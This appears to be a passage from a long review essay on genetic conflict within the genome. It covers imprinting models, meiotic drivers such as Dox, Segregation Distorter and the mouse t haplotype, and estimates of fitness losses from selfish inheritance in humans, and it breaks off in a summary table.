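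The other count includes only the imprinted genes. Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, note that there will often be about as many maternal-origin as paternal-origin genes active at imprinted loci. If no other genes could affect the trait, θ would be close to 0.5. The right count therefore depends on whether mutations in unimprinted genes can move the trait back. They probably can for growth, which a great many genes affect.

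*Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* (Kennedy and Higginson, 2025) models the contest without that unimprinted majority. A mother has two offspring in succession, and the genes of the first influence how much of a limited resource it takes from her. A gene with relatedness r to the second offspring does best when the first takes a share of 1/(1 + r). Matrigenes have a relatedness of one-half, so their optimum is two-thirds. If the offspring have different fathers, the patrigenes' optimum is the whole resource. Each set of genes can move the share toward its own optimum by producing more of some gene product, but this escalation harms the body, and the harm rises with the square of the average escalation.

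When matrigenes and patrigenes act at the same time, and the second offspring gains nothing from harm to the first, the first offspring ends up with 80 percent of the resource, which is closer to the matrigenes' optimum than to the patrigenes'. If the second offspring can recover everything the first loses through harm, the first offspring's share falls to 75 percent. Damage to the shared body is then less harmful to matrigenes, because it benefits a sibling who may also carry copies of them, so selection favors more escalation by matrigenes.

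The 80 percent result is also the optimum for the organism as a whole, because the first offspring's average relatedness to a maternal half-sibling is one-quarter, and 1/(1 + ¼) is 80 percent. The only lasting effect of the arms race is therefore the fitness lost to the escalation, and a biologist who measured only the trait would find no sign of conflict.

Kennedy and Higginson's equations give the size of that loss. An 80 percent share gives the first offspring 0.96 units of fitness. When the parameter for the riskiness of escalation is 0.1, the arms race reduces this by 0.044. Tripling the parameter to 0.3 shrinks the loss to 0.015. Greater risk reduces the total loss because selection stops favoring escalation much sooner.

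The result changes if one set of genes acts earlier in development. If the patrigenes act first and the second offspring again recovers nothing, the first offspring's share is about 76 percent at a riskiness of 0.1 and 93 percent at a riskiness of 1, because early escalation uses up most of the risk that selection on the matrigenes would favor taking. The share is still between the two optima. This version assumes that genes can evolve responses to the activity of other genes in the same body, which Kennedy and Higginson say no one has tested. They also say the relationship between escalation and harm is unknown for any real conflict of this kind, so the fitness losses here illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of its size in humans.

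### Overshooting both optima

Rautiala and Gardner show how a trait can leave the range between the two optima. They adapt a model by the geneticist R. A. Fisher in which a mutation can change a trait by any amount and spreads if it brings the trait closer to an optimum. Their version has two optima, and whether each mutation spreads depends on one of them.

The growth example from the previous section illustrates this, with an optimum of 8 units for matrigenes and 12 for patrigenes. If growth is at 13, selection on matrigenes could favor a mutation that lowers it to 4, since 4 is closer to 8 than 13 is. Selection on patrigenes could then favor a mutation that raises it to 19, which is closer to 12 than 4 is. Growth is now far above both optima, although each mutation was an improvement for the genes in which it arose.

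If all mutations are equally likely, the next successful one is at least as likely to put the trait outside the range between the two sides' optima as inside it. Conflict over one trait also disturbs others, because a mutation can spread because of its effect on the contested trait even if it makes an uncontested one worse. When the two sides are evenly matched and mutations affect two or more traits, the body's expected distance from each side's optimum is greater than the distance between the optima, so both sets of genes would do better on average if the body stayed at the other set's optimum.

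These results rely on frequent, large mutations that each affect many traits. If each mutation affects only one trait, the uncontested traits reach their optima and stay there. The damage is greatest when the two sides have equal influence, and decreases as one comes to dominate.

Even without those restrictions, the harm depends on how far apart the optima are. Adding more traits to the model increases the total harm to the organism, but the average error in each trait stays about the same relative to the gap between the optima. In the earlier example, the best family size was five for one set of genes and six for the other. A contest of this kind would usually produce errors of roughly one child, the gap between the two optima, so a family size of one would be unusually far off.

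### Fragile balances

An arms race can harm the body while barely changing the trait, as with Igf2 and Igf2r. Kennedy and Higginson describe three ways that earlier researchers thought this could happen. Higher output from the contested genes may disturb other traits that depend on them. It may also make gene activity more erratic, so that development goes wrong more often. Finally, two strong opposing influences may be so precariously balanced that a small failure on one side has a large effect.

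Invented numbers for growth, with the individual optimum again at 10, can illustrate a precarious balance. If growth-promoting genes add 4 units and growth-restraining genes remove 4, losing a tenth of the restraint raises growth to 10.4. After an arms race, growth-promoting genes might add 40 units and growth-restraining genes remove 40. Growth is still 10, but losing a tenth of the restraint now raises it to 14, above even the patrigenes' optimum of 12.

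*Disease from opposing forces in regulatory control* applies the same reasoning to the X chromosome. Genes on the X may push a trait toward the value best for females, while autosomal genes push it back toward an intermediate value. If one push fails, the trait could move past the value best for the opposite sex and cause disease.

Suppression can leave a similar weakness. In Scott and West's main model, the suppressor acts only when the distorter is present, and the distorter eventually dies out. If the suppressor is always active, the distorter can remain in the genome, silenced but intact. Crosses between species sometimes separate the distorter from its suppressor and expose a distortion that neither parent species showed.

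This kind of fragility should mostly produce disorders. It would affect some people severely and leave most close to the normal value of the trait, and the trait could end up too high or too low depending on which influence failed. A whole population of healthy adults who prefer small families does not fit that pattern, although an escalated conflict could contribute to infertility or pregnancy loss in some of them.

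### How common conflict is and how much it matters

Rice, by contrast, argues that conflict within the genome is universal and that textbooks should begin with it. He says that parts of the genome interact "more like enemies at war" than like well-matched gears because they are transmitted differently. His examples include mitochondria that kill developing pollen in hundreds of plant species and inherited microbes that kill offspring in thousands of insect species.

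His definition of conflict is broader than Gardner and Ubeda's. It includes alleles that help one sex and harm the other, and arms races between genes in different individuals, such as those for male seminal proteins and the female receptors that respond to them. Much of his evidence therefore concerns conflict between the sexes rather than between genes in the same body.

The remaining examples still show that selfish elements have arisen many times and have strongly shaped how genomes are built, but they do not measure how far the traits of living organisms are from the individual optimum. A long history of distorters and suppressors might greatly complicate the genome while leaving the organism's traits almost where they would have been anyway. Rice finds it intriguing that Mendel's first law usually holds closely, given how many ways genes have evolved to break it. Leigh's argument would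 explain this, but so would the mechanics of meiosis if most genes cannot bias their own transmission.

Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, infer from the existence of well-functioning genomes and bodies that some processes must resolve or reduce conflict. The inference is reasonable, but living species are a biased sample. A population that lost all its males to a driving X chromosome would have died out, so it would not be counted today as a failure of suppression. Rice, Gavrilets and Friberg (2008) also point out in *Sexually Antagonistic "Zygotic Drive" of the Sex Chromosomes* that the known forms of conflict may be incomplete, and they propose a new one. If so, θ may be larger for some traits than current estimates.

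Scott and West's conclusion is also limited to whether selfish elements can move a population away from the individual optimum, where their models start. They do not claim that organisms maximize fitness perfectly, and they mention limits on adaptation unrelated to conflict, such as the supply of mutations. Even if every distorter were negligible, people could be far from that optimum for other reasons, including a change in their environment. Whether the optimum itself amounts to a single maximand, one quantity that the organism appears designed to maximize, is a separate question.

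Small distortions could also add up, because the limit on harm applies to each distorter, not to the organism as a whole. If 50 traits each had a permanent distorter that reduced the number of offspring by half a percent, and the losses multiplied, the total loss would be about 22 percent. It would take nearly 360 such traits to reduce an expected six children to one.

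## Experiments in flies and mice

A normal male of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* has about as many sons as daughters, even though his X chromosome carries *Dox*, a gene that can skew the ratio toward daughters. The suppressor gene *nmy* silences *Dox*, so his offspring show no sign of the genetic conflict. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I* (Tao, Masly and colleagues, 2007) reports that when both copies of *nmy* were broken and the males developed at 16 °C, 97 percent of their offspring were daughters.

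An experiment like this measures how strongly a gene acts when nothing opposes it, not its net effect in a normal animal, where the opposing genes also act. A gene can have an enormous effect when unopposed and still leave normal animals very close to the individual optimum, although the opposition may itself reduce fitness.

### Dox with and without its suppressor

Eggs fertilized by males without working *nmy* survived to adulthood at the normal rate, so the missing sons had not died as embryos. Electron microscopy showed that many of these males' sperm failed to pack their DNA properly, and further tests indicated that the defective sperm carried the Y chromosome.

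Even when unopposed, the distorter varied in strength with temperature. The share of daughters reached 93 percent at 18 °C but was only about 60 percent at 25 °C. To measure fertility, Tao and colleagues gave each male three new virgin females every three days and counted all the offspring. Males without working *nmy* produced less than half as many functional sperm as normal males at 18 °C, but about as many at 25 °C.

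*Dox* also allows a rare test of whether suppressing a distorter does harm. Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*, found an X chromosome on which a small deletion had disabled *Dox*. They bred males with neither a working distorter nor a working suppressor and compared them with normal males, which have both. If suppression damaged sperm, the normal males should have had more abnormal sperm, but the proportions were almost identical, at 5.8 percent in normal males and 5.7 percent in the others. The males with neither working gene also had nearly equal numbers of sons and daughters, with 54 percent daughters at 16 °C.

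This fits Scott and West's expectation that suppression reduces fitness only slightly, though a comparison of sperm and sex ratios could miss a small effect on survival or lifetime reproduction. The result also shows that the flies need *nmy* only because they have *Dox*.

Removing a suppressor can do more damage than a distorter could have done when it first spread. Vedanayagam, Herbette and colleagues (2023), in *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs*, deleted *nmy* and a related suppressor, *tmy*, from the same strain of flies. At 18 °C, about 90 percent of the offspring of males without *nmy* were daughters. Males without *tmy* were completely sterile at every temperature tested, and their chromosomes broke during meiosis. Giving the males X chromosomes that naturally lacked certain *Dox*-family genes reversed both defects.

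A distorter that sterilized every male carrying it would gain nothing from those males, because they would have no offspring. The genes silenced by *tmy* may have become stronger or more numerous after a suppressor was already in place. If so, the sterility reflects how much males now depend on *tmy*, and any one of these distorters would have been weaker when it began to spread than the sterility suggests.

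The genome shows clear signs of this history. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that *D. simulans* has five genes of the *Dox* family and two closely related species have 12 each, while more distant relatives have none. All three species also have two suppressor genes of the same type as *nmy*. These genes multiplied within roughly 250,000 years, yet biologists rarely see the distortion that *Dox* causes.

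### Segregation Distorter in wild flies

Another fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, carries a driver that is easier to find in nature. American Scientist's *Tracking Down a Cheating Gene* (2000) recounts how Yuichiro Hiraizumi, a graduate student at the University of Wisconsin, discovered it in 1956. He crossed white-eyed females with red-eyed males that had one chromosome from wild flies and one from a laboratory strain. Half of the offspring should have had white eyes, but a few crosses produced only red-eyed flies. The wild chromosome in those males, now called *Segregation Distorter* or *SD*, had disabled the sperm that carried the laboratory chromosome.

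Later experiments identified the gene responsible. When researchers deleted it from an *SD* chromosome, both chromosomes reached offspring equally often. When they inserted it into flies with normal chromosomes, those flies distorted transmission as strongly as natural *SD* carriers. Males in which *SD* acts have about half as many offspring as normal males, because half of their sperm fail.

Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues (2009), in *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations*, give the usual frequency of Segregation Distorter as 1 to 5 percent, although a chromosome that reaches nearly all of a male's offspring might be expected to take over. At 5 percent, about one male in ten would carry it. If each carrier lost half of his offspring, the average loss across all males would be about 5 percent, even without suppression.

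Suppression is common. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) crossed *SD* flies with 90 strains descended from wild flies in North Carolina. Without suppressors, the *SD* chromosome reached every offspring. Two of the strains seemed to have too little of the DNA sequence that *SD* targets. In 74 of the other 88, *SD* reached less than 90 percent of the offspring, and the researchers inferred that these strains had suppressors. The abstract gives a lower count of 52 out of 90, but on either count more than half of the strains had suppressors.

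Suppression also had a large benefit. *SD* males with one strong suppressor on the X chromosome averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for *SD* males without it. Selection should therefore favor such a suppressor wherever *SD* is common enough.

But the suppressors may not all have evolved in response to *SD*. Some are common in a Texas population that has no *SD* chromosomes, and changes to many different genes can weaken the distortion. Chang and colleagues suggest that some suppressors came from existing variation. This matters for the waiting times in Scott and West's model, because if a population already contains variants that happen to weaken a new distorter, selection can act on them without waiting for a new mutation.

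### The t haplotype and multiple mating

In house mice, mating behavior seems to be the main force opposing the t haplotype. Only males pass it to more than half of their offspring, and embryos that inherit two copies of the same lethal form die in the womb.

Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, describe a classic model of what should follow if mating is random and nothing else opposes the t haplotype. It predicts that two-thirds of adult mice will carry one copy. The arithmetic can be checked in one generation:

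- Two-thirds of fathers carry the t haplotype and pass it on 90 percent of the time, so it is in 60 percent of successful sperm.
- Two-thirds of mothers carry it and pass it on half the time, so it is in one-third of eggs.
- One-fifth of embryos (0.6 × ⅓) inherit two copies and die.
- Of the survivors, two-thirds again carry one copy, so the frequency stays the same.

Under this model, the t haplotype would kill a fifth of all embryos. In wild populations, it makes up only 5 to 15 percent of the copies of chromosome 17. At 10 percent, one mouse in five would carry it, and the same arithmetic gives a death rate of just under 2 percent, about a tenth of the rate when the haplotype is unopposed.

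Manser and colleagues followed a population in a barn near Zurich, sampling 2,177 pups. The t haplotype became less common over five and a half years and eventually disappeared from the barn, even though females with one copy lived longer than other females. Genetic suppressors appear to be rare in wild mice, and the researchers ruled out inbreeding and the division of the population into small groups as causes. Their simulations showed that multiple mating by females could explain the decline, because sperm from t carriers do poorly against sperm from other males. In *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, Runge and Lindholm (2021) cite controlled matings in which a carrier sired only 11 percent of the offspring when the female also mated with a normal male.

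In this case, the selfish element damages its carriers' own sperm, which limits its spread whenever females have several mates, so the parliament of genes is not the only check on such an element.

### Mice with cells from only one parent

Researchers need a different experiment to study imprinted genes, because every cell normally contains both matrigenes and patrigenes. An embryo with two maternal or two paternal sets of chromosomes dies early, but some of its cells can survive if researchers mix them with cells from a normal embryo. The resulting animal is called a chimera.

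In *Genomic imprinting and the differential roles of parental genomes in brain development* (1996), Keverne, Fundele and colleagues made mouse chimeras in which the added cells had either only maternal or only paternal genomes. They marked the added cells to locate them in the brain. Because the proportion of added cells varied between animals, they compared each brain region with the medulla, at the base of the brain, where neither type predominated.

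On day 13 of development, maternal-genome cells were about three times as common in the cortex as marked cells with normal genomes were in control chimeras, and paternal-genome cells were about half as common. The pattern was reversed in the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, sex and parental behavior. By day 17, paternal-genome cells were six times as common there as control cells and 20 times as common as maternal-genome cells.

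The paternal-genome cells also changed body size. On day 17, embryos with the most of these cells weighed 1,520 milligrams on average, compared with 680 for controls, but their brains were smaller, at 51 milligrams compared with 62. Adult chimeras with maternal-genome cells had forebrains about 24 percent larger relative to body weight. Keverne and colleagues describe these forebrains as significantly larger outright, but in their table only the difference relative to body weight is statistically significant.

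The kinship theory predicts the effects on body size, since patrigenes gain more than matrigenes from heavy demands on the mother. The brain results are harder to interpret because, as Spurrett points out, explaining them would require a theory of why genes from one parent should benefit from a larger brain, or from more of a particular kind of brain tissue.

Chimeras also exaggerate the contrast between the parents' genes. A cell with two paternal genomes has a double dose of the genes that are active only when inherited from the father and no active copy of those active only when inherited from the mother. Such cells can seriously disrupt development, and chimeras that contain them rarely survive birth. In a normal mouse, every cell in the cortex and hypothalamus has a genome from each parent, so neither region is purely maternal or paternal. The experiment shows that imprinted genes can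 strongly affect growth and brain development, but it does not measure how far a normal brain is from the individual optimum.

### Deleting Igf2 and Igf2r

Disabling a single imprinted gene is a more precise test. In experiments published in 1990 and 1991, Thomas DeChiara, Argiris Efstratiadis and Elizabeth Robertson disabled the growth-promoting gene *Igf2* in mice. Mice that inherited the disabled gene from their father were born much smaller than normal, but those that inherited it from their mother were of normal size, because the maternal copy is already silent in most tissues.

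Deleting *Igf2r*, which restrains growth, has the opposite effect. Pups that inherit the deletion from their mother are unusually large, and most die around birth. They can survive if they also lack *Igf2*, which shows that the deaths result from too much of the growth factor that *Igf2r* normally helps remove.

The rescue resembles the result in flies without *Dox* or *nmy*, but it is a poorer guide to the harm caused by opposition between genes. Male flies without *Dox* develop normally, so removing it allows a fair comparison. *Igf2* makes a growth factor that embryos need, and losing it stunts them whether or not there is any conflict. To measure this harm in mice, researchers would have to reduce the activity of both opposing genes, keep growth normal, and see whether the mice survived and reproduced better than usual.

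The size of a deletion's effect also doesn't show how far apart the matrigenes' and patrigenes' optima are. Removing a car's brakes would greatly change its speed, even if the driver and passenger disagreed about the right speed by only a mile an hour.

### Effects on behavior

Researchers have found that several imprinted genes affect behavior. One is *Grb10*, whose active copy in the brain comes from the father. Garfield and colleagues reported in 2011 that mice without this copy were less likely to back down when they met another mouse in a narrow tube, which suggested that the gene normally reduces social dominance. Rienecker and colleagues tested the idea in more detail in 2020 and concluded that the gene instead affects the stability of social behavior. In a separate study that year, they found that mice without the paternal copy took more risks.

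The evidence on *Peg3*, another gene active only when inherited from the father, is contradictory. Li and colleagues reported in 1999 that mothers without a working copy cared poorly for their pups, which often died. In 2016, Denizot and colleagues disabled the gene in a different way and found normal maternal care and nursing. The earlier result may have depended on the particular mutation or the strain of mice. *Peg3* is therefore weak evidence that imprinting shapes parental behavior.

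More recent work on *Magel2* provides stronger evidence. Higgs and colleagues (2023) first found that imprinted genes are especially active in a group of hypothalamic neurons that control parenting. They then tested mice without the paternal copy of *Magel2*, the only active one. Mothers, fathers and females without pups of their own all did worse at retrieving pups and building nests.

But a gene can be imprinted and necessary for parenting without causing conflict over parenting. The kinship theory predicts no conflict over trade-offs between a parent and its own young unless the parent's care also affects other relatives. The direction of the effect also matters, because if deleting the paternal copy of *Magel2* makes parents care less for their young, the normal copy helps them raise offspring.

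Some wild mice carry the t haplotype and others do not, so researchers can test its effects without deleting any genes. Runge and Lindholm placed 136 young mice, half of them carriers, in outdoor enclosures that they could leave only by swimming through a water barrier. Of the 24 that left, 16 were carriers. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and somewhat clearer after the researchers accounted for sex (p = 0.03), but it agreed with their earlier observations of free-living mice. In a separate test, carriers that came out of a tunnel explored more than other mice, but they did not run more on a wheel.

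This is fairly direct evidence that a selfish element can change an animal's behavior, but it is not clear evidence of conflict over that behavior. Females in crowded populations mate with more males, which puts a male carrier at a disadvantage. If he moves somewhere less crowded, he may have more offspring, which would benefit both the t haplotype and many of his other genes. Runge and Lindholm note that the interests of the t haplotype and its carrier are aligned in this respect. The driver damages the male's sperm, but the behavior it seems to promote may increase his reproduction.

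## Selfish inheritance measured in humans

Geneticists cannot arrange matings between people or delete a human suppressor gene to see how it affects the children. But they can count which gene copies reach a man's sperm, search family records for runs of sons or daughters, and look for pieces of DNA that a child has and neither parent does. These counts measure selfish inheritance rather than lost fitness, because a gene copy can reach more than half of the children without reducing how many there are. Estimating lost fitness from these counts requires assumptions, and in most cases the data give only an upper limit on the share of offspring that an average person loses.

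### Sperm from 25 men

Two siblings should inherit the same copy of a gene from a given parent half the time. Zöllner, Wen and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Extensive Transmission Distortion in the Human Genome*, reported slightly more sharing, 50.43 percent, although no single place in the genome stood out. Such an excess among living siblings could come from selfish inheritance, but it would also arise if embryos with certain variants died.

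Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022), in *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, avoided that problem by looking at sperm. They used DNA sequences from 41,189 sperm, with between 969 and 3,377 from each of 25 men. The sequences covered only about 1 percent of the DNA in each sperm. But all of a man's sperm carry pieces of the same two sets of chromosomes, so the researchers could compare the sperm to reconstruct both sets, then infer which copy each sperm had at almost every point.

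No gene copy was in significantly more than half of any man's sperm. The strongest candidate for a distorter was a stretch near the end of chromosome 2 that one man passed to 56.2 percent of his sperm. With so many places tested in 25 men, a deviation of that size could easily be chance. Two sperm from the same man shared 49.9996 percent of their variants on average, so the sperm did not show the excess sharing that Zöllner and colleagues saw in siblings.

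For a man with the study's average number of sperm, 1,711, the study had a 91 percent chance of detecting a copy that reached 58 percent of them and a 68 percent chance of detecting one that reached 57 percent. It would usually have missed a copy that reached 55 percent. Drivers as strong as *Segregation Distorter* in flies, which reaches nearly all of a male's offspring, would have been obvious if they destroyed sperm before the men gave their samples.

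The test would have missed one famous driver, however. The t haplotype in mice impairs the swimming of rival sperm, but the impaired sperm would still be counted. Carioscia and colleagues point out that they sampled sperm indiscriminately and so could not detect competition within the ejaculate. They also left out highly repetitive DNA, including the regions around the centromeres, the parts of chromosomes that the cell's machinery attaches to during division. Some drivers in other species sit in such regions, although a strong driver should also distort the transmission of neighboring DNA, which they did examine.

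Twenty-five men are also too few to represent rare variants. If a human driver were on 1 to 5 percent of the copies of its chromosome, as *Segregation Distorter* is in wild flies, the chance that at least one of the 25 had exactly one copy would be 39 to 92 percent.

These limits give a rough upper bound on how much a distorter that the study missed could reduce the number of offspring. Suppose one person in nine carries it, a frequency at which there is only about a 5 percent chance that none of 25 men would. Suppose also that it reaches 58 percent of a man's children and half of a woman's, for an average of 54 percent. By Scott and West's condition for the spread of a distorter, it could then reduce its carriers' number of offspring by at most 7.4 percent, or 0.8 percent averaged over everyone. This estimate applies to one distorter that acts before ejaculation and is still spreading. There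 might be several such distorters or none.

### Competition to enter the egg

Chromosomes can cheat in a different way when eggs form. The cell that gives rise to an egg divides unevenly. One of the resulting sets of chromosomes ends up in the egg, and the others go into tiny cells, called polar bodies, that die. A chromosome that tends to end up in the egg is therefore passed on more often, without destroying anything that would otherwise have become a child.

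The best-known human example is the Robertsonian fusion, in which two chromosomes with centromeres near their ends join into one. About one person in a thousand carries such a fusion, usually without knowing it. Family studies have found that female carriers pass the fusion to more than half of their children who have a balanced set of chromosomes, while male carriers show no clear bias. Carriers have more miscarriages because some of their eggs or sperm contain too much or too little DNA, and some male carriers have low sperm counts. Even if every carrier lost half of their children, the population would lose only 0.05 percent of its children.

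Selfish inheritance may do much more harm by producing embryos with missing or extra chromosomes, the leading cause of pregnancy loss. The biologist Laurence Hurst has argued that competition between centromeres to enter the egg causes many of these errors. On his account, selection against the competing centromeres is weak because a woman who loses an embryo early can soon conceive again. This is a human case of the reproductive compensation that Schenkel and colleagues describe.

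Nobody has measured how much of the loss comes from such competition, but compensation limits how much the competition can reduce family size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that births would otherwise come 30 months apart and that a lost embryo delays each one by two months. The mother would then have about 6 percent fewer children than she would without the losses. If competition caused only a third of the losses, it would reduce the number of children by about 2 percent. Losses later in pregnancy cause longer delays and sometimes harm the mother's health, so the reduction could be larger for some women.

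### Sons, daughters and a family in Utah

A driving X or Y chromosome should be detectable from family records, without DNA tests. Brothers share their father's Y, so if it drives, both should have more sons than expected. In 2020, Brendan Zietsch and colleagues looked for such resemblances in Swedish population records, using 14,015,421 pairs of cousins. They found that the sex of a person's children did not predict the sex of a sibling's children. They estimated the heritability of offspring sex ratio, the share of its variation due to genetic differences, at zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval that had an upper limit of 0.002.

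Song and Zhang (2024), in *In search of the genetic variants of human sex ratio at birth*, objected that even a sample of this size could miss real genetic differences, because the sexes of two children provide very little evidence about a parent's underlying chance of having a son. In their simulations, the families showed almost no heritability even when that chance was as heritable as height. They also searched the DNA of 431,735 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found one variant associated with having fewer brothers. Only 0.25 percent of gene copies carried the variant, and no neighboring variants showed the same association. Song and Zhang acknowledge that the association could be spurious.

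Harper, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2026) reply in *No Evidence of Genetic Basis to Variation in Human Offspring Sex Ratio* that Song and Zhang's criticism of the Swedish study contained an error. For a variant with a frequency of 10 percent that changes the chance of a son by 10 percentage points, Song and Zhang had put the study's chance of detecting the effect below 0.1 percent, because they used a threshold meant for testing millions of variants at once. With the right threshold, the chance is 90 percent. Zietsch also co-wrote the reply, but the correction is a matter of arithmetic. They concede that rare variants would remain practically undetectable, so the Swedish data count against common sex-ratio drivers but not against one confined to a few families.

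In *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*, Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026) searched genealogies of 76,445 people in Utah and found a line of men, spanning seven generations, with unusually many sons. The 33 fathers in the line, who should all have carried the same Y chromosome, had 60 sons and 29 daughters. The researchers suggest that this Y chromosome may be a driver.

The statistical case is weaker than it first appears. If sons and daughters were equally likely, a single male line would be at least this lopsided about once in a thousand times. But the researchers report testing 26,865 male lines, so about 27 that extreme would turn up by chance. Their corrected probability, 0.025, matches a correction for only about 24 lines, presumably those that met the test's requirement of more than 75 children. Slightly more than half of all babies are boys, and using Sweden's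 51.4 percent as the expected share of sons raises the corrected probability to about 0.06. Males were only 50.2 percent of the Utah records, though, so the right baseline is uncertain.

The 75-child cutoff also introduces a bias. Only sons extend a male line, so a line that happens to have many sons early on is more likely to grow large enough for the test. Baldwin-Brown and colleagues also ran tests that shuffled the sexes of everyone in the family tree, but these kept the tree's shape fixed and so do not remove the bias. The records were anonymous, and the study included no DNA or sperm from the family. Sequencing living members and counting their X- and Y-bearing sperm would be a much better test.

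The Utah researchers also cite evidence that the sexes of siblings cluster. A study of more than 146,000 pregnancies, reported in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Biological sex at birth isn't random, study finds*, found that women who had already had two or three girls were more likely than not to have another. But parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to try for a third, which alone can make families of all boys or all girls too common in the records. *Natural variation in the human sex ratio* (1999), an analysis of 815,891 Danish children, found that the sexes of earlier siblings had no independent effect on a child's sex.

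If the Utah chromosome does drive, its carriers may lose very little fitness. Every child has one mother and one father, so when the sexes are about equally common, sons and daughters produce almost the same number of grandchildren on average. If 51.4 percent of the population is male, parents whose children are 67 percent sons can expect 0.9 percent fewer grandchildren than other parents with equally large families. This estimate excludes any fertility the man loses along with his X-bearing sperm, and it assumes that the driver stays rare, since a common one would leave the population short of women. While a driver is rare, the average loss across the population is close to zero.

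### New insertions of mobile DNA

Transposable elements still insert extra copies of themselves into human genomes. In *Whole-genome analysis reveals the contribution of non-coding de novo transposon insertions*, Borges-Monroy, Chu and colleagues (2021) searched the genomes of 2,288 families that each had a child with autism. After correcting for insertions that their method would miss, they estimated that one birth in 21 has a new insertion. The autistic children and their unaffected siblings had new insertions at similar rates overall, which suggests that most do little harm. But in genes already linked to autism, insertions of one type were more common than expected in the autistic children and not in their siblings.

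The rate may depend heavily on the father's age. Li, Aston and colleagues (2025), in *Direct identification of de novo mobile element insertions from single molecule sequencing*, found 51 new insertions of *Alu*, the most active human element, in sperm from 14 men aged 28 to 62. The average was 7.4 insertions per 100 sperm, and among the healthy samples the rate rose by about 0.3 per 100 with each year of age. Borges-Monroy and colleagues' figure for *Alu* is about half that, one in 29 births. The sperm donors' median age of 41 may explain part of the difference, and some embryos with insertions may die before birth.

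A few insertions cause serious disease. Gardner, Prigmore and colleagues (2019), in *Contribution of retrotransposition to developmental disorders*, examined the protein-coding DNA of 9,738 children with severe developmental disorders and of their parents. They found nine new insertions of transposable elements, four of which probably caused the child's symptoms. Those four cases are 0.04 percent of the children, whereas about 24 percent had a harmful new mutation of some kind in a gene known to cause such disorders. Wijngaard, Demidov and colleagues (2023), in *Mobile element insertions in rare diseases*, estimate that routinely looking for insertions would diagnose one more patient in every 3,000 to 4,000.

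Diagnoses are a poor measure of lost fitness, because they miss mild harm and embryos that die. A classic argument by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane lets us estimate the loss from the mutation rate instead. Over many generations, selection removes harmful mutations as fast as they arise. A severe mutation greatly harms one or two people before it disappears, while a mild one slightly harms many. Either way, the average loss of fitness per person roughly equals the number of new harmful mutations per person.

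The loss depends on how many new insertions are harmful. The 2019 study found that selection acts about as strongly against insertions in exons, the parts of genes that code for protein, as against mutations that cut a protein short. It detected no selection against insertions in the stretches between exons. Of the 50 sperm insertions that Li and colleagues could place on the standard human genome map, one was in a protein-coding exon. If one in 50 new insertions is harmful, and one occurs per 21 births, the loss is about 0.1 percent. That fraction rests on only one insertion, but the rate was similar in the children with developmental disorders, with six new exon insertions among 9,738 children, or 0.06 percent. If every insertion were harmful, the loss would be nearly 5 percent.

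### A mitochondrial mutation in Quebec

A mitochondrial mutation can harm men without that harm helping the mutation spread. Men do not pass on their mitochondria, so selection through men cannot remove the mutation, however badly it harms them. Biologists call this effect the mother's curse.

The first evidence for this kind of selfish inheritance in humans came from Quebec. The review *Investigating the Impact of a Curse* describes how Emmanuel Milot and colleagues (2017) combined genetic data with genealogies and historical records to follow the mutation T14484C among French Canadians. The mutation can cause Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, a disease that usually leads to blindness and affects mostly men. The mutation persisted for about three centuries despite the harm to male carriers.

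The mutations that cause Leber's disease reduce fitness and still persist, but they affect few people. According to *Optic Nerve Structural and Functional Changes in LHON-Affected and Asymptomatic Maternal Relatives*, the disease occurs in between one in 30,000 and one in 50,000 people, and about half of men and a tenth of women with such a mutation lose their sight. At the higher incidence, roughly one person in 9,000 would have a mutation. If no male carrier had children, the average loss of fitness across the population would be about 0.006 percent.

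The disease figures may understate the number of carriers, because researchers tend to find families in which many members are ill. If carriers were ten times as common, the ceiling would rise to 0.06 percent, although most of the extra carriers would presumably be healthy and have children. The calculation covers only Leber's disease. Other mitochondrial mutations might each slightly reduce men's fertility or health, and their combined effect is unknown.

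### Biased repair of DNA

Another distortion, GC-biased gene conversion, affects the whole genome. As eggs and sperm form, paired chromosomes break and the cell repairs them, sometimes by copying a short stretch from the partner chromosome. Where the two chromosomes differ by one letter of DNA, the repair favors G and C over A and T. This bias is well documented in humans, but it affects stretches too short for Carioscia and colleagues' method to detect.

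The bias favors a letter of DNA regardless of its effect on the body, so it can spread a harmful variant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repair copies over a site in one of every 200,000 eggs or sperm and favors G or C two times in three. A parent with one G and one A at that site then passes on the G 50.00008 percent of the time. Under the same condition for spread as before, the bias could overcome a loss of up to about 1.7 offspring per million.

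Selection would hardly affect a variant with so small a disadvantage. Geneticists estimate that the human population's long-term effective size was only about 10,000, and at that size, chance can spread variants that reduce the number of offspring by up to about one in 20,000. Biased repair therefore makes the most difference at recombination hotspots, where these breaks are concentrated. If a hotspot had 100 times the repair rate in the example, the bias could overcome a reduction of about one in 6,000. But hotspots change location quickly in evolutionary terms, which limits how long the process can favor any one variant.

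Estimates of the total harm vary because they depend on how many slightly harmful variants have spread through biased repair and on what would have happened without the bias. Biased repair also removes some harmful mutations, because it favors G and C, while mutations turn G and C into A and T more often than the reverse.

It is also unclear how to add up many tiny losses. If everyone had 10,000 such variants, and each reduced offspring by 0.01 percent, multiplying the losses would mean that people have 63 percent fewer children than someone with none of the variants, but no such person has ever existed. And if families compete for limited food or land, a handicap that everyone shares may not reduce the number of children at all. Any percentage given for the total loss would therefore mean little without a stated comparison.

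### Adding up the estimates

| Source of loss | Average loss of offspring | Assumption behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One sperm distorter that Carioscia and colleagues could have missed | Up to 0.8% | One person in nine carries it, at the highest cost that lets it spread |
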